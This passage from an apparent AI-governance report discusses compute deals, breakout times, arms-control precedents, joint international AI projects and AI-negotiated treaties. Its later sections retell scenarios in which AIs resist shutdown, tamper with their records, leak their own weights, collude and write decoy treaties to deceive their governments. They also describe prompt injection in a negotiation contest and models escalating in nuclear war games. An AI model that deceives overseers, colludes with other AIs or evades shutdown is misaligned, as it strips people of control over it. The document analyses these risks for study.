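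Having more chips also shortens the breakout time. Scher and colleagues note that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the factories that make them, anyone who cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they accept that this shortens the breakout time.

Under Plan A, a covert project on hidden chips would be slow, but a government that openly broke the deal could use its declared data centres, which hold far more chips. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, argues that these extra chips could fuel an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly design better AIs. By the AI Futures Project's figures, the world's compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes such an explosion about five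 times faster.

The table applies those figures to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030. The rows for 2031 and 2032 assume the scenario's growth of about fivefold a year.

| Year the deal collapses | Compute, relative to 2030 | Speed, relative to 2030 | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2031 | 5 | 3 | 4 months |
| 2032 | 25 | 10 | 5 weeks |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 2 weeks |
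| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

The last figure depends heavily on the assumption about speed. If speed rose only with the square root of compute, the 2040 explosion would take almost four days, still much less time than governments usually need to agree on a response. A party that cheated could also gain an advantage almost at once by switching on algorithms that researchers had published and regulators had banned.

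Forethought adds that the harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. If an intelligence explosion in 2031 would almost certainly have killed everyone, a faster one later is little worse. But a chip shortage might have prevented any intelligence explosion, in which case Plan A's data centres would create the danger.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy. After the deal, the United States builds in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds in Canada, next to the United States. The chips also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival government. If the deal collapses, each country blows up its own data centres as it leaves, because it could not defend them.

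*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, explains why the sites are so close to the rival. If they were farther away, the two countries might fight over them, one might seize and hold its own, or both might decide that destroying them was too much trouble. If the sites were destroyed, each country would fall back on a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", roughly in proportion to what it owned before the deal. The scheme resembles MAIM, except that the countries agree on the targets in advance and can destroy them without firing a missile.

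Forethought doubts that enforcement would work in time. Inspectors would have to notice a violation within hours or days, while a country that cheated might have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. It could meanwhile disable the shutdown mechanism, copy its new models elsewhere and fly in troops to protect the site. Enforcement would also be harder with a third power, because if Europe caught up and put some of its data centres near China, Washington would have to trust Beijing to destroy them.

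The more serious doubt is whether a government would choose to carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, America refrains from attacking Russia because Russia would strike back. The same reasoning would lead China to spare America's data centres even if America cheated, because China would lose its own in return. China would also go from having more than half as much compute as America to having a tenth as much. By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, but in cold storage the United States has 80% and China 8%.

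Destroying the data centres would not be enough either, because chip factories and robots could soon replace them. Governments would also have to destroy the factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems make the decision without human approval. This would make the threat more credible but would require a lot of trust in the AIs.

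Forethought leans towards starting the other way round, by banning new data centres and letting software improve slowly. Governments could build more data centres later if they needed them, but would find it very hard to demolish ones that people relied on. The drawback is that software improvements may lead to AIs whose reasoning nobody can follow, whereas developers with plenty of compute can use less efficient AIs that reason in readable text. New algorithms would also leak to covert projects more easily than chips would. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, and thinks the AI Futures Project isn't either.

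### A window of a decade or two

Plan A's designers expect their deal to end, so they plan to finish alignment work first. Astral Codex Ten estimates they would have a decade or two. A covert project might eventually catch up, and cheaper hardware would make hidden training easier. Delay also leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI might help to prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But the biggest worry is that the agreement collapses, as nuclear agreements have.

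The AI Futures Project gives the deal roughly even odds of collapsing or seriously decaying within ten years, which is about 7% a year if the risk is constant. The chance that the deal survives t years is then 0.5^(t/10), or 47% for the eleven years the scenario needs, 25% for twenty years and 3% for fifty. At the same rate, MIRI's halt would have a one in eight chance of lasting thirty years. But the risk could fall over time if keeping the deal becomes a habit, or rise if higher stakes make the deal harder to keep.

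*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the others to respond, at around 20%. It treats the deal breaking down as a larger and more neglected danger. It estimates a 95% chance of a great future if the world carries out Plan A well for ten years, compared with 20% if there is no slowdown. If half of all attempts failed and every failure ended badly, the overall chance of a great future would still be about 48%. That is a reason to try even a fragile deal, but the calculation depends heavily on the 95% estimate, which is one advocate's guess.

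### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran signed its nuclear deal in July 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. It gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium, and let the IAEA monitor what remained. In return, the other countries lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions. By American estimates, the time Iran would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

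The penalty for cheating was unusually well designed. Any party other than Iran could complain to the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that measure, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning.

The Iran nuclear deal took effect in January 2016, and Donald Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016, which Iran corrected. Trump objected mainly to the deal's terms, because its limits would start to expire after ten years and it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. He also complained that inspectors lacked free access to military sites.

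The enforcement system failed because it was built to punish only Iran. When the United States restored its sanctions, the other parties had no comparable way to penalize it. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in stages. By 2024 American officials put its breakout time at one or two weeks. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants, and that September the UN sanctions returned.

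Barack Obama had also made the deal without asking the Senate to approve it as a treaty, which made it easier for his successor to leave. Plan A's deal runs from 2029 to 2040, so it would have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

### New START

New START was a formal treaty and lasted much longer. It took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Both countries met the treaty's limits by the 2018 deadline, and in 2021 they extended it for five years, the only extension it allowed.

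Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When Washington tried to restart them in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Moscow refused, saying that Western sanctions prevented its inspectors from travelling. In January 2023 the State Department declared Russia in violation for blocking inspections, and a month later Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. American officials later thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit slightly, but they saw no large build-up.

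The quarrel therefore caused the loss of inspections, rather than the reverse. Russia offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty ended, but Trump did not accept, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Knox warned in January, in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026), that each country could deploy hundreds more warheads within weeks and that their deployed forces could double within a few years.

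### When cheating did matter

Both agreements support Plan A's expectation that politics will end a deal before inspectors fail, but they are only two cases. Messmer (2026) writes in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* that over the past 20 years the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms control treaties, and cheating was central to the end of at least one.

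| Agreement | In force | How it ended | Violation by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States left to build missile defences | A banned Soviet radar, which Moscow later dismantled |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States left over a Russian missile | The missile itself |
| Iran deal | 2016–2018, for the United States | A new president rejected the terms | None serious |
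| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended it, then it expired | Russia's refusal of inspections |

In 2014, more than a decade after the INF Treaty's inspections had ended, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The treaty had a commission for such disputes, but it proved ineffective, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Future formats of nuclear arms control*. Russia denied the charge and deployed the missile, and the United States left the treaty five years after the accusation. The dispute over the Soviet radar took about as long to resolve. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989.

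The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German specialists, considers binding treaties the most stable form of arms control because they are comparatively hard to leave. The ABM Treaty guided American policy for about three decades. A treaty of that kind would probably give an AI deal a better chance of lasting until 2040 than a personal understanding between two presidents. But governments could argue about a missile or a radar for five years because one violation did not decide the contest. With AI, even the ABM Treaty's six-month notice period for withdrawal would be too long, because by 2033 Plan A's data centres could complete an intelligence explosion in two weeks. An AI treaty would need a way to disable the new chips when a country gave notice, before it was free to use them.

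## Joint projects and shared access

Two countries that make a deal but keep their own AI projects can start racing again at any time. A joint project might prevent this, because neither country would have a project of its own to race with. But people who call for an "international AI project" mean at least three different things, and most of these arrangements leave the separate projects running.

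In a joint laboratory, several countries build the most advanced AI together and stop building it anywhere else. The United States and China don't do this in any of the AI Futures Project's scenarios. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the leading American companies join one project, but China keeps its own. In the race ending, two AIs, rather than the two countries, jointly design an AI.

Countries can also keep separate projects and open them to each other, as in Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country regulates its own companies and everyone can verify what the others are doing. The plan has no common laboratory or world regulator. Kokotajlo hopes AI would become an ordinary product, with competing brands and a published list of ingredients.

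Shared access spreads the benefits of AI without changing who builds it. Countries might get access to the models, a share of the profits or a supply of chips. Plan A and the Centre for Future Generations' "Licensed utopia" both offer some of these benefits, and in Plan A some countries would also host data centres, according to Astral Codex Ten. These benefits can persuade smaller countries to accept the rules, but they would not reassure a rival, because whoever runs the models can cut off access.

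### Why have only one project?

If only one project is allowed to build frontier AI, it can pause for six months to investigate a worrying result without being overtaken. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) argues that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable while AIs were rapidly improving themselves. A single project could also guard its model weights more easily.

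American officials planning the control of atomic energy in 1946 made another argument for joint ownership. If only an international body may run dangerous plants, an inspector who finds a nationally run plant has found a violation and doesn't have to work out what the plant is for. Similarly, a joint AI laboratory would spare inspectors from checking whether each large training run followed an approved plan, since every large run elsewhere would be illegal. They would still have to look for hidden chips and check that data centres serving customers were not training models.

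The argument also works only if every country that could race either joins the project or obeys its ban. The main proposals differ on whether China would be a member.

### A world monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the purest form of joint laboratory, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. MAGIC's members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere else, the same limit as in MIRI's later draft treaty, and lower the limit as algorithms improved. Cloud companies would enforce the ban, since they already track the size of their customers' jobs. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips.

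Any country could join the project, and the United States and China might champion it together. The laboratory would be in a neutral place such as Singapore, and its computers would not be connected to the internet. Staff would accept monitoring of their private lives and could go to prison for leaking secrets. They would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023) makes the same proposal and stresses that a global cap on compute would let the researchers work without a race.

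Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to this. They also give no voting rule, although the members would have to decide when a model was safe enough to justify building a stronger one. The members could easily disagree, as American and Chinese regulators do in Plan A in 2031, and someone would need the authority to settle the dispute.

### The "CERN for AI" family

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a popular model for joint AI projects. Twelve European countries founded it in the 1950s to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public, so CERN offers little guidance on running a laboratory that has to keep secrets.

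The name "CERN for AI" now covers very different plans. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name. Some would create a public rival to commercial laboratories, some would test models, and some would give Europe more computing power. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage uses the name to mean merging frontier AI efforts into a single secure project. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes one facility for all frontier training, which would share its models under an international agency's supervision.

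In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The allies would run a pilot project, scale it up and absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come only in the fifth and last phase.

The most detailed blueprint is a European one, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). It proposes an institution that would start with EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Governments would vote on strategy, with votes weighted partly by investment. The institution would publish its safer models, license the weights of riskier ones to vetted companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own servers, where customers could use them without holding a copy. Members that passed technology to outsiders could be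 expelled. The first three years would cost €30–35 billion.

This laboratory would add another competitor to the race, since nobody else would have to stop. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* expects such a project to stay two or three generations behind the frontier. It considers a merger of the leading companies more useful for safety but unrealistic, because their chief executives would resist it and founding a new institution is much easier than combining rivals. It prefers a treaty with clear prohibitions, followed by an inspectorate.

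### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought prefers the model of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone but wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and needed another 12.5% to pass important decisions. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so some Europeans had to agree. The network reached every continent by 1969. In 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American share at 40%.

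"Intelsat for AGI" proposes a project with nine founding countries. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need its permission to train a model using more than 10²⁷ FLOP.

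Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders, so any four of the allied founders could block them.

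The founders would each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of them would have to agree to unlock them. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but leaders of every founding country could shut them down. These measures are meant to stop Washington from seizing the project. The encryption would help less once a model was running, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. The allies would then depend on whatever off-switches the American government had not disabled.

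Forethought would invite China to join later, because it assumes Washington would not accept China as a founder. Even if China bought all the shares on sale, the founders would have 67% of the votes, enough to outvote it on everything. If China stayed out but stopped training frontier models, it would get restricted access to the project's AIs and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also get a share of the 10%, which would come to less than 1% of the project if every country qualified. If China kept training frontier models, members would exclude it from all AI-related trade.

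| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | European CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country | Nine founders, then others | EU countries and close partners |
| China | Possible co-founder | Possible later member | Not among the founders |
| Voting | No rule proposed | By shares, 52% American | Partly by investment |
| Model weights | In one isolated facility | In encrypted parts held by the founders | With the institution, which may publish or license them |
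| Work outside | Illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs permission above 10²⁷ FLOP | Continues |

Forethought also wants the project to do training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down when necessary. To Beijing, this would look much like the American lead that Anthropic hopes for, backed by allied money and chips. Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict, and calls its support for an international project tentative. Intelsat's Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small and did it little harm, but a rival project to build superintelligence would be much more dangerous.

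### What the partners take home

A joint laboratory would teach its members how to build the technology they had agreed not to build alone. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed secret despite employing about 130,000 people. Stalin knew about the project, though the public did not. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came with the British team, gave Soviet agents the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design.

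The British also learned enough to continue on their own. They had joined the American project in 1943 and expected the cooperation to continue after the war. In 1946 Congress banned sharing atomic secrets, even with allies, and the next year Britain decided to build its own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested the bomb in 1952.

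AI methods would be easier to take home than nuclear ones, because a researcher can remember an algorithm and use it without building a plutonium plant. A government with scientists in the laboratory might copy nearly everything and use it to speed up a covert project. MAGIC would threaten those scientists with prison, but the threat would not deter a scientist whose government had ordered the theft and would protect him at home. Slow research would help more, because there would be less to copy.

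A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspected that no multilateral project could stop the technology from spreading, and thought this might be reason enough to reject the idea. Intelsat didn't have to prevent its technology from spreading among members, since it gave them free access to its inventions. Plan A also accepts that methods will spread, and concentrates on guarding the weights. But an employee of the AI evaluator METR points out in *Total research transparency would be nice* that publishing the methods would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property, and expects governments to settle for a weaker arrangement based on outside auditors.

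A single laboratory also concentrates power, because whoever controlled the only superintelligence could dominate the other members and the rest of the world. Forethought hopes that democracies would insist on checks because each would fear the others. Plan A relies instead on several companies and countries being at the same level, but any of them could then start racing again.

### The Baruch Plan

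The United States proposed a joint project of this kind in June 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to reactors, and do its own research. It would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Countries that broke the rules could not use a veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

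Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

Moscow had several reasons to refuse Baruch's version. It would have had to open its mines and factories while the Americans still had their bombs, and the Americans would have known how to make more even after disposing of them. The United States and its friends had a majority in the United Nations, so Moscow expected them to control the new authority. The Soviet Union was secretive, and foreign inspectors would have seen how weak the war had left it. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may not have accepted any plan that ended it. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposal in December 1946 by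 ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Intelsat for AGI has the same weakness, because the United States and its friends could always outvote China. Even Plan A may have this problem. A commentator on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that other democracies would have much say in the plan's group of governing countries, because China would object that it could be outvoted.

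Deciding who makes concessions first should be easier today than in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Chinese AI laboratories are now not far behind American ones. Both countries could stop their own training on the same day, as they do at the start of Plan A, so neither would have to trust the other to follow later.

### Two space stations

The International Space Station is a more successful example of rivals working together. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, partly to give Russian rocket engineers an alternative to working for countries such as Iran. Russia in turn agreed to restrict its exports of missile technology. Americans and Russians have lived on the station together since November 2000, including after Russia's attacks on Ukraine in 2014 and 2022.

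The International Space Station partnership has lasted partly because neither Russia nor the United States could easily leave with its half. The station has relied mainly on Russian engines to stay in orbit and on American solar panels for most of its power. Each partner owns the modules it supplies, so the station is closer to Plan A's separate but open projects than to MAGIC. Russia already knew how to build space stations, and the partners could connect their modules without teaching each other to make rockets. Forethought's divided weights would make partners in an AI project similarly dependent on each other, but only until one of them obtained a complete copy of the model.

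China is not a partner in the station. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese companies without specific permission, and it has kept renewing the rule, known as the Wolf Amendment. Later versions let NASA go ahead if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work won't leak sensitive technology or involve officials responsible for human rights abuses.

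The rule also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios now directs. In 2011 Congress's auditors found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. The Justice Department thought Congress had no power to restrict diplomacy in this way.

China went on to build its own space station, Tiangong, and has kept crews there continuously since June 2022. An AI laboratory run only by democracies could likewise lead to a separate Chinese project. But including China would require Congress to allow far closer cooperation than it has accepted in space, on a technology with greater military value.

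The Wolf Amendment has left some room for cooperation on safety. In 2021 NASA exchanged orbital data with China's space agency so that their Mars orbiters would not collide. Congress might accept a similar exception for AI safety research long before it accepted a shared laboratory.

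## Treaties negotiated by the AIs themselves

Governments that would not build AI together might still accept an AI-brokered treaty, in which their AIs settle most of the terms and human leaders approve the result. Both endings of *AI 2027* include one, as does *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* In each story, at least one government does not know what it has really agreed to.

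An AI could do four jobs in such a treaty: advise human negotiators, bargain for a state by choosing the offers itself, inspect sites and report only whether they comply, or enforce the terms. People can ignore a bad adviser, but they may be unable to dismiss a bad enforcer, because an enforcer has to be strong enough to stop a government that wants to cheat. The AIs in the scenarios start as advisers and later design the enforcer.

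### The race ending of AI 2027

In this ending OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, a misaligned model, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. By 2028 most senior American officials rely on Agent-5 for advice. Only the Chinese model, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it had the chance. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other against the humans.

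Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same case to Beijing about the United States. Both countries let AIs run the military build-up, and by the end of 2028 the new factories produce a million robots a month. By 2029 each side has missiles that are harder to intercept and insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them.

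The AIs then propose replacing themselves with a successor they design together, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want America and China to flourish. International monitors watch as the old chips are replaced with new ones. The treaty is a real compromise between the two AIs rather than between the two countries, and Consensus-1 inherits the distorted goals of both AIs and has no rival left. It waits while diseases and poverty disappear and people come to trust it, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

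Only the AIs gain from this treaty. The monitors can confirm that the chips have changed, but they cannot determine the new AI's goals. The outcome of the talks depends on OpenBrain's decision two years earlier to keep Agent-4. The leaders sign mainly because they fear war, and much of that fear came from the same advisers who are now offering them peace.

The AI Futures Project thinks a jointly designed successor could work in principle. If developers knew how to make a superintelligence follow a company's written rules, they could also make one follow a treaty. The project calls this impossible today, and in the race ending only the AIs learn how to do it.

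### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, OpenBrain shelves Agent-4 and starts again with models whose reasoning people can read. DeepCent suspects that its own model is also misaligned, but the company cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it settles for a quick fix that everyone in the room thinks will probably work. By April 2028, OpenBrain has a superintelligence called Safer-4.

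At a summit in June, some American delegates get advice from Safer-4 through earpieces, and the Chinese consult DeepCent-2 on custom laptops. The Americans warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and say they could prove it if they had access to its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer tests designed by Safer-4 that China could run in its own data centres. China has older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans reply that DeepCent-2 has been running security at those data centres and may have sabotaged the tests, and the talks make no progress.

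In July DeepCent-2 offers Safer-4 a deal without its government's knowledge. It might do this through euphemisms in its public writing that Safer-4 would understand and DeepCent-2 could easily deny. It admits that it does not care about China and asks what Safer-4 will give in return. According to the AI Futures Project, the two divide outer space by something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than a traditional negotiation. Safer-4 and its American partners are stronger, so they get most of the resources and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government in exchange for a few per cent more of the resources.

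The AIs also write a decoy treaty for the public, which appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. Consensus-1 will secretly enforce both agreements. Its first duty is to uphold them regardless of later orders or attempts to retrain it, and the new treaty-locked chips will run only Consensus-1. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. In 2030 protests break out in China, the government's AIs sabotage the government's attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. China then joins a world government that the United States clearly controls.

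Rulers have used decoy treaties before. In 1670 Charles II of England secretly promised Louis XIV of France that he would declare himself a Catholic, in return for French money. Later that year several of Charles's ministers signed a second version without the promise, unaware that the first existed. In DeepCent-2's case, the negotiator is the one deceiving its own government.

The United States gains most from the treaty in the slowdown ending, but its leaders can verify little more than China's can. They have to rely on Safer-4's account of what DeepCent-2 offered. AIs also wrote most of the tests and arguments that persuaded OpenBrain to trust Safer-4, and the company's human researchers can no longer keep up with the work. The result therefore depends on whether OpenBrain's alignment training succeeded, which it did in this ending. The AI Futures Project still leaves open whether the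 American public wins or only the small committee that controls Safer-4.

### Three AIs divide up space

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Agent-4 resists being shut down. It does much of OpenBrain's security work and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy so that it can ally with DeepCent's model. When OpenBrain's doubts about it leak, the American president has Agent-4 and Elara-3, a model from the rival company Elaris Labs, test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records. The president shuts it down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. In November 2027 Agent-4 leaks its weights onto the internet, and more than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, start using it.

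Agent-4 and the Chinese AI, now called Deep-2, gain control of many countries' weapons and work on new viruses, but they estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world. In December, after Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the two AIs offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 will get half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and the United States and its allies the remaining quarter. Elara-3 reports everything to the White House, which accepts the deal. Other governments hear only about an arms control treaty.

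The misaligned AIs have only a 10% chance of victory but end up with 75% of space. People might accept this because a quarter of space is already more than they could use for a very long time. If they value that quarter at 95% of the value of all of space, they would rather have it for certain than take a 90% chance of getting everything. The misaligned AIs value each extra galaxy as much as the last, so they would settle for any share above 10%. Both sides therefore prefer a wide range of splits to war, and the AIs get a share near the top of that range. Elara-3 also cares about the people a war would kill, which weakens its bargaining position against opponents who don't.

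This treaty begins with measures that people can check. The new chips will take nearly a year to make, so governments first shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, with foreign inspectors on site. Because only 13% of the compute had been serving customers, AI companies can still offer a reduced service. Intelligence agencies hope to keep hidden compute below 5%, which is more than three times the worst case in Plan A's central estimate for China. The inspectors cannot see the secret terms in Consensus-1, and even the AIs are not entirely sure they have built them in correctly.

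The United States survives because Elara-3 is loyal and the treaty holds for the year before the new chips are ready. The Chinese leadership again learns too late that its AI has betrayed it. The author found it hard to say whether the deal would hold or collapse into a world war, and wrote the version in which it holds partly because that was easier to work out.

### Programs that read each other

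The AIs in these stories also face a commitment problem, because each would like to make a deal now and break it after becoming strong enough. They might solve this by showing each other the programs that will make their decisions.

In the simple game used earlier to describe the race, both countries get 3 if they hold back and 1 if they race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs instead of choosing moves, and each program can read the other before it acts. Cooperation can then be stable, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Suppose both countries submit this program:

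*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, race.*

Both countries hold back and get 3. If China submits anything else, the American program races and China gets at most 1. The same is true if America switches, so neither side gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. Two programs that always race are also an equilibrium, so showing the code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

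The test is fragile because it would count a program with one extra space as different, even if it behaved identically. Researchers therefore designed programs that look for a mathematical proof. One, DupocBot, holds back only if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will hold back too. Nobody can exploit it as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

It is less obvious what two copies of DupocBot would do, since each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that they cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough. The theorem says that a system which can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. The system can prove that if a short enough proof of this statement exists, both copies will find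 it and cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof does exist.

Ordinary programs are much harder to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs could read each other's code. Analysis worked so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

### Would this work for real AIs?

Consensus-1 resembles Tennenholtz's pair of identical programs because both countries run the same AI. Inspectors could confirm this by comparing hashes of the two copies, without understanding how the AI works.

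The replacement machines also protect the switch to Consensus-1 while it is under way. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a country that breaks the deal after replacing 30% of its machines. It would have to fight those replacements as well as all of its rival's machines. If each country started with 100 units of strength, the cheat would have 70 and its opponents 130.

A stronger country could safely break the deal for longer. Suppose strength depends only on the number of machines, and America starts with 70 units and China with 30. America would stay stronger until it had replaced about 29% of its machines, when each side would have 50 units. China would therefore want America to start replacing its machines first.

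All this assumes that the program a country shows is the one it runs. A government could show one AI and use another, keep a second one in a hidden data centre, or run the approved AI with secret instructions. Scher and Thiergart describe a partial remedy, in which secure hardware confirms that the model inspectors test has the same code and weights as the model in use. As with treaty-locked chips, a determined state might still defeat the hardware. A government that handed over the weights for inspection would also give its rival a copy of its best AI.

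Neural networks cause a deeper problem, because people cannot read them the way they can read Tennenholtz's one-line program. Inspectors could see all of a model's trillion numbers and still not know whether it would break a treaty if it had the chance. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that conditional cooperation is hard to achieve between such black boxes, and has AIs write their policies as ordinary code instead. But this code binds an AI only if it controls what the AI does.

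AIs may come to understand how other AIs work before people do. In AI 2027's race ending, Agent-4 works out how its own mind functions and rewrites much of it as very long, obscure code. Two such AIs might be able to make binding promises to each other that no human could understand.

Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between AIs mainly as a danger, because developers often use one AI to supervise another, and the two might collude. They simulated programs that had partial information about each other and found that the programs cooperated more as they learned more. A government that helped two AIs trust each other might therefore also be helping them conspire against it.

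### What happens when language models bargain

Language models already negotiate with each other in experiments. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest competition, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for an AI negotiator. All the negotiators ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. In about 120,000 negotiations, they bargained over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair.

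AI negotiators told to be warm reached agreement more often. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading one issue for another, they also earned more points overall. But in the deals they reached, they got a smaller share than colder negotiators, while dominant negotiators got a larger share. Human bargaining shows similar patterns.

Some entrants also used prompt injection, in which a negotiator slips instructions into its messages and the other model obeys them as if they came from its own side. Human diplomats rarely face this risk. A model that follows its opponent's instructions is in effect working for the opponent, even if it has no goals of its own.

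In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three more capable models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

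| Share of the sides each model played | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times by accident |

The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never chose any. Payne suggests that their training may have made giving in hard to learn, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game may also have discouraged concessions, because every match ended with a winner. The results don't show how the models would behave if a government told them to reach a settlement.

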